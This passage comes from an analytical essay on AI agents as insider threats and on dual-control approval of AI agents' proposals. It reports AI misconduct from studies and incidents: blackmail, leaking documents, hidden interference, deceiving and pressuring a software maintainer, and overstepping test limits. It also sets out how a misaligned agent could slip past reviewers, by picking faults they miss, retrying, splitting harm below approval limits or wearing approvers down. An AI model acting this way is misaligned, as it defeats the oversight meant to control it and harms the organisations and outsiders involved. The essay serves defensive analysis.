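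Under such a broad definition, an agent that misreads a blurred 3 on an invoice is also an insider risk. The definition suits a security agency deciding what to monitor, because a leaked secret does the same damage whatever caused the leak. It is less helpful for designing an approval rule, which has to treat slips and fraud differently. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misconduct in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to real work.

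Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, an AI researcher, reach a similar position from a narrower definition. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". Their longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), compares human and AI insiders on features such as intention, outside influence, concealment and access. It also adapts the usual division of personnel security into checks before an organisation trusts someone and monitoring afterwards.

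Shlegeris (2025), in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, expects AI agents to need the access of a company's engineers while being as numerous as its outside users, which would combine the hard parts of guarding against each group. A company such as Facebook protects itself from its users with automated limits that hold whatever a user types. It can't restrict its engineers as tightly, because they need wide access to do their jobs, so colleagues review their code and approve sensitive commands. This is manageable because engineers are far fewer than users and the company can dismiss an engineer it catches misbehaving.

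Even if a harmful act has only a 1% chance of getting past review, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63% when 100 instances each try it once. But when reviewers catch the first attempt, they may discover a problem with every instance, whereas catching a dishonest engineer tells them little about the rest of the staff.

One reader objected in the comments that AI is "a tool" with no intent, the next step in automation after scripts and macros. Others argued that an agent has nothing to gain by behaving well or lose by behaving badly, and doesn't need an employee's wide access. A company could give it permission for one task at a time, which would frustrate a human worker but not a machine. One commenter guessed that a fifth of the access would provide at least four-fifths of the benefit. Shlegeris was unsure how much access agents would need. This seems to be the most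 practical point in the dispute, because an agent with little access can't do much harm, whatever it is called.

### Motive and concealment

People who spy on their own country usually do it for money, ideology or ego, or because someone coerces them. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that AI models have none of these motives but can still occupy "an insider-like position" once they have access and discretion. The models in the 2025 experiments started leaking documents because their employer had changed its business strategy, and mostly behaved well when there was no such conflict. An ordinary script does not do this, so the objection that AI models are just tools is right only about their lack of human motives. An operator has to plan for this pattern whether or not it reflects anything that could be called a motive.

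The lack of a human motive removes some useful warning signs. An AI agent, for example, has no bank account for an investigator to examine. Financial investigation helped to catch Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means.

Fraudsters nearly always need to hide what they do, but AI agents vary more. Some announce what they have done, some hide it, and some make false statements with no apparent purpose. Martin and Mercer warned in 2025 that apparent deceit might just be statistical prediction applied to an ambiguous request. The evidence that it is sometimes more than that is now stronger. In a case Graves describes, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and a method for translating its internal activity into words suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection.

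### Vetting

Martin and Mercer suggest that when an AI model is vetted, its published description could serve as its CV, and a public body could keep a record of its misconduct. A developer can also run the model through thousands of invented situations, study its training data and inspect its internal activity, none of which an employer can do with a job applicant. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such vetting can keep a model out of use.

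*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and diverges only in use. The survey doesn't show how many misaligned agents would pass the tests.

Tests can also miss misbehaviour simply because it is rare. If a model misbehaves in one job out of 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 perfectly realistic tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Real tests are also imperfect copies of the work, and a model may detect them. Graves therefore recommends vetting models repeatedly, as intelligence agencies do with their officers, and checking them again when their training or tasks change.

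### Deterrence and dismissal

Martin and Mercer use deterrence only against outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI, since those people can at least worry about being caught. The 2025 experiments are discouraging about deterring the AI itself, because the prospect of replacement, the nearest thing to dismissal, set off the blackmail. Salib proposes that the law give AI systems incentives of their own, perhaps through legal duties and powers like those of corporations. This might work on an agent that pursues goals over a long period, but nobody has shown that it would.

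Deterrence also requires that the offender still be around to be punished. An employee who cheats must keep working with colleagues who may find out. Many agents start each job with no memory of the last one, and the instance that did the damage may have finished running before anyone notices. As one of Shlegeris's commenters put it, most current agents, unlike people, are not playing a repeated game.

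Removing a faulty AI agent therefore differs from dismissing an employee. Another exchange under the same article compares 100 human programmers with 100 instances of one model. If one programmer keeps releasing dangerous code, the company can dismiss that person and lose 1% of its workforce. If one instance does so, shutting it down achieves almost nothing because the other 99 share its tendencies, and changing or withdrawing the model affects all 100. Companies do replace models that perform badly, as one commenter replied, but a model that goes wrong in one job out of 10,000 does the other 9,999 properly, so a company loses far more by withdrawing it than by dismissing one clerk.

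Withdrawing the agent doesn't undo its earlier work either. Graves notes that an intelligence agency would also have to find out which reports the model had shaped and which decisions had relied on them. The same is true after an agency catches a human spy, but a model may have contributed to far more reports.

### Aims that are slightly wrong

The blackmail scenarios involve crimes that almost anyone would recognise. An agent whose aims differ only slightly from its operator's is a harder case for dual control. The *Systematic Survey* compares it to an employee who has sincerely adopted a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such an employee seems loyal, passes audits and does valuable work.

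Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments a month, and its training has made it slightly too inclined to please suppliers. In 9,990 cases this makes no difference, because the company also wants to pay correct bills on time. In the other ten, the goods arrived damaged or late and the company would want to withhold some of the money, but the agent proposes paying in full. An audit of 100 payments chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

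Ten honest mistakes would be just as hard to find by sampling, but some would favour the company and others the supplier. A clerk who saw one would agree that it was wrong. The agent's ten payments all favour suppliers. If its aim stays the same, it will probably propose similar payments next month, even if someone corrects these ten.

A corrupt clerk who takes money from a supplier knows the payment is improper and has to hide the reason for it, which gives an investigator something to find. The agent may instead state its reason openly, by noting that prompt payment protects a valuable relationship. Every fact in the note may be true, and a sensible manager might say the same about a different bill. To reject the proposal, the checker has to know what the company wants in this case and notice that the agent has weighed it wrongly. A long record of good proposals makes that harder. Martin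 and Mercer warn that people may come to trust a mostly accurate model too much and let a very damaging falsehood through.

An agent can also know that an act is forbidden without treating it as wrong. In the 2026 simulations, agents interfered with an experiment because they objected to what it would do to another model, and leaked documents that seemed to reveal a danger to the public. These were not honest errors, because the agents knew they were going against instructions. They also don't fit the auditors' definition of fraud, because the agents sought no unjust advantage and often told people what they had done.

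People can fail in this way too, like the crew in Sandia's report that uses its weapon without orders because of faulty intelligence. Sandia's category of deliberate unauthorised acts depended on whether anyone had authorised the act, and a second person can often check this without knowing what the first was thinking.

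## When both approvals come from AI models

A second AI model could review an agent's proposals far more cheaply than a team of people, so companies have a reason to use AI for the checker as well as the maker. The protection this gives depends on how often the checker fails when the maker has already failed.

Two AI models can both approve a bad payment because they make the same mistake, such as reading a blurred 3 on an invoice as an 8, or because they share an unintended aim, such as paying suppliers in full even when the goods arrive damaged. A checker that misreads the invoice is still trying to stop bad payments, so a sharper scan would help. It would not help if the checker shares the unintended aim, because that checker approves the payment even when it reads the invoice correctly.

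### How often models make the same mistake

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may still choose different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average across pairs was 42% for 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 60% for 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been about 13% and 33%.

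This measure shows what share of double errors would get through if a company treated agreement as approval, but not how often both models err. In the earlier example of double data entry, one in twenty double errors matched exactly and got through. For an average pair of models on HELM, twelve in twenty would get through.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Accuracy was more strongly linked to agreement. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between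 them. A company that buys two brands for independence could end up with two nearly identical models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at the trend with capability. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a measure that allows for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

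CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so two models with different top answers still count as fairly similar if each gives the other's top answer almost as much probability as its own.

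Suppose two fully confident models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, so CAPA is 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. In another experiment, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct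 and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51% against 41%). A checker like this would be most lenient towards a maker that resembles it.

### Measurements on newer models

Each payment approval decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful figure is how often they are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this by having models choose the better of two responses to a prompt and calculating the correlation, r, between their errors. It is 0 when the models err independently and 1 when they always err together.

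GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set of responses, about safety, they were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

If a maker and a checker each err in 8% of cases and r is 0.56, the checker misses about 60% of the maker's errors, compared with 8% for an independent checker. This dependence is slightly stronger than "high dependence" on the THERP scale, whose weights work in the same way as r when both parties have the same error rate.

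Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, and by a standard statistical formula their nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Copies of a single model may add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68 and the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The tasks differed, so these correlations are only roughly comparable.

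*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects to such figures on the grounds that two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models on the first set of responses barely changed. In Kohli's study, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. For a company choosing a checker, why two models fail together matters less than whether they do, as with the clerks and their blurred invoices.

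### When the maker and checker share an aim

Tests like these say little about shared aims, because a harmful aim has nothing to gain from most test questions. The arithmetic of dependence still applies. Suppose the maker and checker each have a probability p of being disposed to a harmful act, meaning that they would propose or approve it if they had the chance. If r is the correlation between their dispositions, the probability that both are disposed to it is:

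p² + r·p(1−p)

The first term is the multiplication rule for independent parties, and the second is what correlation adds. When r is 1, the terms add up to p, so the pair is no safer than the maker alone. The table shows results when p is 0.05.

| Correlation (r) | Probability that both are disposed to the act | If the maker is, probability that the checker is too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 (1 in 400) | 5% |
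| 0.6 | 0.031 (about 1 in 32) | 62% |
| 1 | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 100% |

The middle row uses a correlation close to the one Hossain and colleagues found for mistakes. It is only an illustration, because models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily have similar aims.

The probability p means something different for employees than for instances of a model. If 5% of a company's 100 employees would join a fraud, five are dishonest and 95 are not, so a randomly chosen reviewer will probably be honest. With 100 instances of one model, the 5% is the probability that training left the model with a harmful aim, which either all the instances have or none do. Choosing the reviewer at random therefore doesn't help.

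Adding checkers doesn't help either. Three independent employees would all be dishonest one time in 8,000, but three instances of the same model would all have the harmful aim one time in 20. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) puts insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees but warns that close to all of a company's AI agents could be adversarial.

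A developer who tests one instance of a model learns something about all of them, but better vetting reduces the risk less for a pair of instances than for a pair of clerks. If it lowers the chance that a single approver is dishonest or misaligned from 5% to 1%, the chance that two independent clerks are both dishonest falls by a factor of 25, while the chance that two instances share a harmful aim falls only by a factor of five.

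A correlation of 1 is an upper limit, because training may produce an aim that appears only with certain instructions or documents, and a model may not act on its aim every time. In the 2026 simulations, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in some runs of a scenario but not in others. Suppose that either all instances or none have a harmful aim, but each one acts on it independently at random, half the time. If the checker otherwise does its job perfectly, it blocks half of the harmful proposals. The correlation between the two parties' harmful acts is then about 0.49, even though the correlation between their aims is 1.

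### What a shared aim does not settle

A checker that shares the maker's aim will approve a proposal for that reason only if it recognises that the proposal serves the aim and favours letting it pass. If the aim is to please suppliers, this is easy to recognise, because the invoice shows who will receive the money. Other cases are harder. Suppose both models aim to avoid being replaced, and the maker proposes cancelling a contract with a rival AI company, describing this as a way to save money. A checker that sees only the contract and its price may reject the proposal as a poor bargain, although it would have supported the real purpose.

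If the checker would recognise half of such proposals and favour half of those it recognised, the chance that a shared aim lets one through would fall from 0.05 to 0.0125. These fractions are invented, and the checker could still approve some of the other proposals by mistake. But the example shows that the formula gives the chance of a shared disposition, which may be well above the chance that the disposition lets a harmful act through.

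A shared tendency can also make the two parties behave differently because they have different tasks. Suppose training has left both too eager to complete their tasks. The maker's task is to get invoices paid, so it proposes a payment that it shouldn't. If the checker's task is to find faults, the same eagerness might make it search harder or invent faults. But if its task is to clear a queue of proposals, it may approve them too readily.

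If a model aims to preserve itself, a further question is whether it treats another instance as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models whose weights anyone can download about an identical copy running elsewhere. Fewer than 1% of the responses called the copy "me". The researchers then trained versions of the models on statements about what "I" refers to. These statements contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

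Versions that had learned to identify with their weights (the numbers set by training, which every copy shares) called the copy "me" in 70% of responses. They approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18%. Versions that had learned to identify with a single running process never called the copy "me". Shared weights therefore don't determine whether one instance would side with another, and training that doesn't cover how to behave can change whether it would. The study used hypothetical situations and did not test whether a model would approve a copy's harmful act.

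If the maker and checker share a misaligned aim about the outside world, the checker can approve a bad payment without any loyalty to the maker. A checker that aims to keep suppliers happy would approve the same overpayment whether it came from another instance of the same model, a rival company's model or a human clerk. The slightly wrong aims that are hardest to notice in audits are therefore also the most likely to pass a checker that shares them.

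### Checkers from another model family

A company could use a checker from a different model family, meaning another developer's line of models. This avoids one weakness of having a model check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers had hidden which model wrote each one. A model from a different family may also have learned from different data and miss different errors.

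Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by new sessions of Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, or 43%. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 57%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair, a difference small enough to be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than those by a new session of Claude.

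The 57% was also among the best results from several pairings of the same reviews. Other mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. A program determined which errors each review had found, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. The experiment still gives some reason to prefer a capable reviewer from another family, but even the best mixed pair missed 65 errors.

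Whether two models come from different developers is a poor guide to how independent their errors are. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The average between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models chose correctly just 66% of the time. By a rough calculation, a small model would miss about 45% of a leading model's errors, compared with 60% for another leading model. It would also reject about a third of correct proposals, compared with 3% or 4% for a leading model. The small model would therefore be only modestly better than rejecting half of all proposals at random, and someone would have to deal with its false alarms.

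A company can look for models that are both capable and different. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the ordinary writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of responses together, since texts that share patterns can be stored in less space. They adjusted for simpler similarities, such as how often each character appeared, and then looked at the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. Shared failure beyond chance was about half as common among the pairs whose writing differed most as among the most similar pairs. This is a correlation within one group of models, and the study did not test whether choosing a checker this way catches more errors. Testing the two models on past proposals with known outcomes would be more direct.

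Software engineers have long tried to make separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using different models, agent software and programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. On 429 of those cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs wrongly used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

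Combining programs still helped: when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Part of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times on its own. However, the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a fault that most of the programs share. Similarly, a second approval is good at stopping errors peculiar to one model but much weaker against errors common to both.

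A checker from a different model family probably protects better against shared aims than a second instance of the same model, because each developer trains its models separately. Nearly all the hidden interference in the 2026 simulation came from Gemini, although the researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. This suggests that when a maker would interfere, a checker from a different family might sometimes not go along with it.

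Developers also share some methods and material, which could give their models similar aims. In the 2025 experiments, for example, models from every developer leaked confidential plans at least sometimes. If several developers reward models for finishing tasks and give too little weight to staying within limits, changing supplier won't remove the resulting tendency to overreach. The correlation between model families' aims may be well below 1, but a company has no good reason to assume it is 0.

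### Instructions, context and fixed rules

Different instructions can help even when the maker and checker are instances of the same model. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), such a checker can find mistakes that the maker missed because it can concentrate on testing particular claims, look up a source again or redo a calculation, and compare several attempts at the same task to see where they disagree. For example, an agent preparing a payment may never look at the delivery record, while a checker told to confirm the delivery will open it. But if nobody tells the checker to examine a claim, it can miss the same mistake as the maker.

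Giving the checker different instructions can also remove an aim that came from instructions. In the 2025 experiments, for example, an assigned goal led models to leak documents, and a checker without that goal would have less reason to approve a leak. An aim that came from training is harder to remove this way. Telling a checker to protect the company's money may not help if its training has led it to treat prompt payment as the best way to do so.

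A separate context means the checker starts a new conversation without the maker's earlier messages or reasoning. Like an independent check in a hospital, this keeps the maker's conclusion from influencing the checker. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how ten models judged computer code and other actions. The models were often more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier work than when it appeared as a user's submission in a new conversation.

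In one coding test, models rated a working piece of code above a broken one about 99% of the time when they judged the code in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the code appeared as the model's earlier message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same response. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem came mostly from where the code appeared in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues think models' leniency toward their own code is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion, but it can let the same bad proposals through.

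How much a separate context helps is uncertain. Song found no significant difference between reviews in a new session and reviews in the original conversation, although the new sessions also lacked the original request, which may have hidden an advantage. But a separate context is easy to set up, and it can stop a hijacking from spreading. If hidden text in an invoice has taken over the maker, a checker that works only from the purchase order and delivery record will never read that text, but a checker that opens the same invoice may follow the same hidden instruction. A new conversation also doesn't change an aim that is in the model's weights.

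Fixed rules give the clearest protection against shared aims. Ordinary software that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list has no aims to share with the maker, and a persuasive note cannot change the result. It stops a payment to an unlisted account whether the maker misread the number, fell for a forged invoice or meant to send the money there. This works only if the agents cannot edit the list or send payments by another route.

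A fixed rule can apply only the tests written into it. It can compare a payment with the contract price, but it cannot easily determine how much to withhold for damaged goods. An agent that aims to please suppliers could overpay approved ones while staying within every limit. A rule can also contain a mistake, especially if the company has an AI agent write it. The programs in the study by Ron and colleagues had no aims when they ran, but many still contained the same fault. If the same model prepares payments and writes the software that checks them, its misunderstanding of a contract could affect both the payments and the checks.

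## When a human approves the proposals of an agent with its own aims

Giving a person the final approval removes one danger of an all-AI pair, because a person cannot have picked up a harmful aim from the agent's training. But even a loyal approver who knows the work well and reads every proposal carefully may stop far fewer harmful acts than their record suggests, because that record measures how well they catch honest mistakes. An agent with a harmful aim may choose a kind of act the approver tends to miss, try again after a refusal, spread the harm over acts too small to need approval, or press the approver to give way.

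### Average faults and chosen faults

Suppose a reviewer misses 1% of payments with a wrong amount, which stand out against the invoice, but 60% of payments for substandard work, which look correct on paper. If substandard work accounts for 15% of an honest clerk's faulty payments, the reviewer misses about 10% of the clerk's faults overall:

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 60% = 9.85%

That average holds for honest mistakes. But an agent that favoured a supplier could pay it for substandard work without altering the amounts, and the reviewer would miss 60% of those payments.

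The average miss rate depends on the clerk's mix of faults as well as on the reviewer. If substandard work made up only 2% of the clerk's faults, the same reviewer would miss about 2% overall. The company might conclude that its reviewer was excellent, yet the agent's chance of success would still be 60%. More training might not help either. If the reviewer learned to catch every wrong amount, the average in the first example would fall from 9.85% to 9%, but the agent's chance of success would not change.

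Reviewers can be good at finding one fault but poor at finding a similar one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The new code accepted information from users without checking it. Each participant saw one of two randomly assigned versions. One contained a security weakness that textbooks often describe, and the other let users gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both faults came from the missing check, had much the same remedy, and could be found from the code shown. Participants were still much better at finding the textbook weakness.

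The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a security weakness. Some who had missed it now found it, but 60 of the 146 never did, although 105 of the participants had at least three years of professional experience. The participants had not known at first that the study was about security, so a reviewer who expects an attack might do better. No maker chose the fault in this experiment, but the results show how much a maker could gain by choosing it well.

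An agent can end up with the faults that its reviewer misses without planning to or even knowing that a reviewer exists. Training can cause this if it rewards the agent whenever a person approves a proposal. Out of 10,000 faulty payments in the first example, the reviewer would approve 900 for substandard work and 85 with wrong amounts, so about 91% of the rewarded faults would involve substandard work. Real training is less tidy, but if the agent's later faults came in those proportions, the reviewer would miss about 55% of them instead of 10%.

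### Repeated attempts

Now suppose the reviewer misses only 2% of harmful proposals, whatever their kind, and each review is independent of the others. If the agent makes 100 attempts, and a rejection has no consequence except that the proposal fails, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If the operator stops the agent the first time the reviewer catches it, the chance is 2%, because the agent has to succeed on its first attempt. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, and only the response to a rejection differs. The table shows the cases in between.

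| When the operator stops the agent | Chance that a harmful proposal gets through first |
|---|---|
| After the first rejection | 2% |
| After the third | 5.9% |
| After the tenth | 18% |
| After the 35th | 51% |
| After the 100th | 87% |

Offices usually treat a rejection as routine. The clerk corrects the payment and resubmits it, which is sensible because an honest clerk's second version is probably better. If a company stopped its agent at every rejection, a reviewer who caught ten honest mistakes a day would halt the work ten times. The company therefore has a good reason to let agents try again, but doing so with a misaligned agent moves the company down the table.

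Attempts are rarely independent. A reviewer who has just caught a suspicious proposal will probably read the next one more closely. If the miss rate fell from 2% to 0.5% after the first rejection, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 40% instead of 87%. But a rejection can also help a misaligned agent, especially if the reviewer explains what was wrong, as they might to help an honest maker improve. If each rejection raised the agent's chance on the next attempt by one percentage point, it would need only 18 attempts to have an 87% chance of at least one success.

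Stopping the agent the first time it is caught helps much less if the agent chooses an act that the reviewer often misses. If the reviewer misses 60% of payments for substandard work, the agent's first attempt will probably succeed, and an average of 1.5 such payments will go through before the reviewer catches one.

### Harm in pieces too small for approval

People can avoid an approval limit by dividing a transaction. Suppose a manager may spend up to $5,000 without a second signature and wants to give a friend's firm a job worth $24,000. The firm sends five invoices for $4,800 each, and the approver never sees any of them. Each invoice may be accurate, so the evidence is the pattern of several payments to one supplier, close together and just below the limit.

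A similar practice with cash is a crime in the United States. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report breaks the law even if the money was earned legally.

Splitting invoices takes a person some effort, and a colleague might question each extra invoice. An agent can prepare thousands of small payments as easily as five. A spending limit may also fail because the company applies it to each instance of the agent separately. If 100 instances may each spend $5,000 without approval, together they can spend $500,000.

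An agent can also spread harm across so many proposals that an approver would let each one through even after looking at it. Suppose an agent gets each of 10,000 payments wrong by $20. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors mostly cancel out, and the company typically ends up about $2,000 above or below the right total (the square root of 10,000, times $20). If every error favours the supplier, the company loses $200,000. An agent with a slight preference for pleasing suppliers might do this by settling every doubtful charge in their favour, without any plan to stay below a limit.

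A reviewer who judged these payments one at a time might be right to approve each of them, since disputing a $20 payment can cost more than $20. The miss rate would then not measure the company's loss, because no single payment was worth stopping. Permissions can accumulate in the same way. An agent may have a sensible reason for each folder it asks to read and still end up with more access than anyone would have granted in a single request.

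### Pressure on the approver

A clerk who keeps resubmitting a rejected payment soon annoys the colleague reviewing it, and usually stops because the two have to keep working together. An agent can ask again, warn of late fees and write a longer justification each time, without embarrassment. If this wore the reviewer down enough to raise the miss rate from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise from 18% to 34%.

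Pressure can also come after the decision. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer did so because he had rejected its code. The attack came too late to change that decision, but a maintainer who expects a public attack has a reason to approve the next submission.

Agents put more elaborate pressure on a reviewer in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and were aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment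 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent used deception to press a maintainer of a public software project to approve a harmful change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful cyber activity. The public does not get the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and had not previously thought that models with alignment training needed to be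 told.

AISI credited human judgement and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but wrote that the margin had been narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is weak evidence of how often reviewers would succeed, since a maintainer who missed half of all such attempts would still have an even chance of stopping any one of them. AISI's agents could act on the internet without anyone's approval, and the last defence was a stranger who happened to be careful and whom AISI had not appointed as a checker.

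The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of them around the start of October, it tightened internet access, added monitoring of each test as it runs, and changed how it designs tests. These measures do not depend on an outsider noticing something wrong.

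### What a refusal means to the agent

The incident also affects the calculation about repeated attempts, because the agent considered trying again after someone publicly challenged its change. Agents in other runs found and reused material that one agent had left in public, so stopping only the instance that a reviewer caught may leave others to continue its work.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident in a simulation, giving Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and letting it carry on. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition was far more effective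 than facts that only implied one, but an operator cannot rely on an instruction to make an agent stop after a rejection.

The team also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six each did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

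Among the models that held back, five, including GPT-6 Astra, mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it might if the obstacles went away. A model that reasons this way may treat a human approver as one more obstacle. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may explain some of the improvement.

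Reading an agent's reasoning would not always have warned an approver. In the replays where models continued the attack, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by asserting that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and an approver who believed this would have thought the agent was doing its job.

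Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued with the attack even in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. An approver might therefore learn more by asking an agent about the consequences of its proposal than by reading its case for it. The wording of the question matters, though. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more unsound arguments that the maintainer was simulated than any other model they compared.

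### How well an agent can predict its approver

The selection argument is weaker if the agent does not know what the reviewer misses. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fault, and the reviewer misses 60% of one kind and 1% of each of the others. An agent that picked a kind at random would succeed about 4% of the time, because it would usually pick one that the reviewer almost always catches. That is lower than the honest clerk's 10% in the first example.

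Mythos 5's mistakes about the maintainer suggest that agents can be very poor at predicting what a reviewer will overlook. It most often argued that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. A model that cannot tell whether its reviewer is a person is unlikely to predict which faults the reviewer will miss. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly unsound arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. Misjudging the reviewer made this agent more willing to attack, so a reviewer might face more attempts, but cruder ones.

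A human approver also has none of the agent's training. An agent can predict what another instance of the same model would overlook by considering what it would overlook itself, but this is a much worse guide to what a person would overlook. People differ from one another, and the same person may check a delivery record one day and forget to the next. The agent can still predict some human mistakes, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about the mistakes people make, and training that rewards human approval can teach them more.

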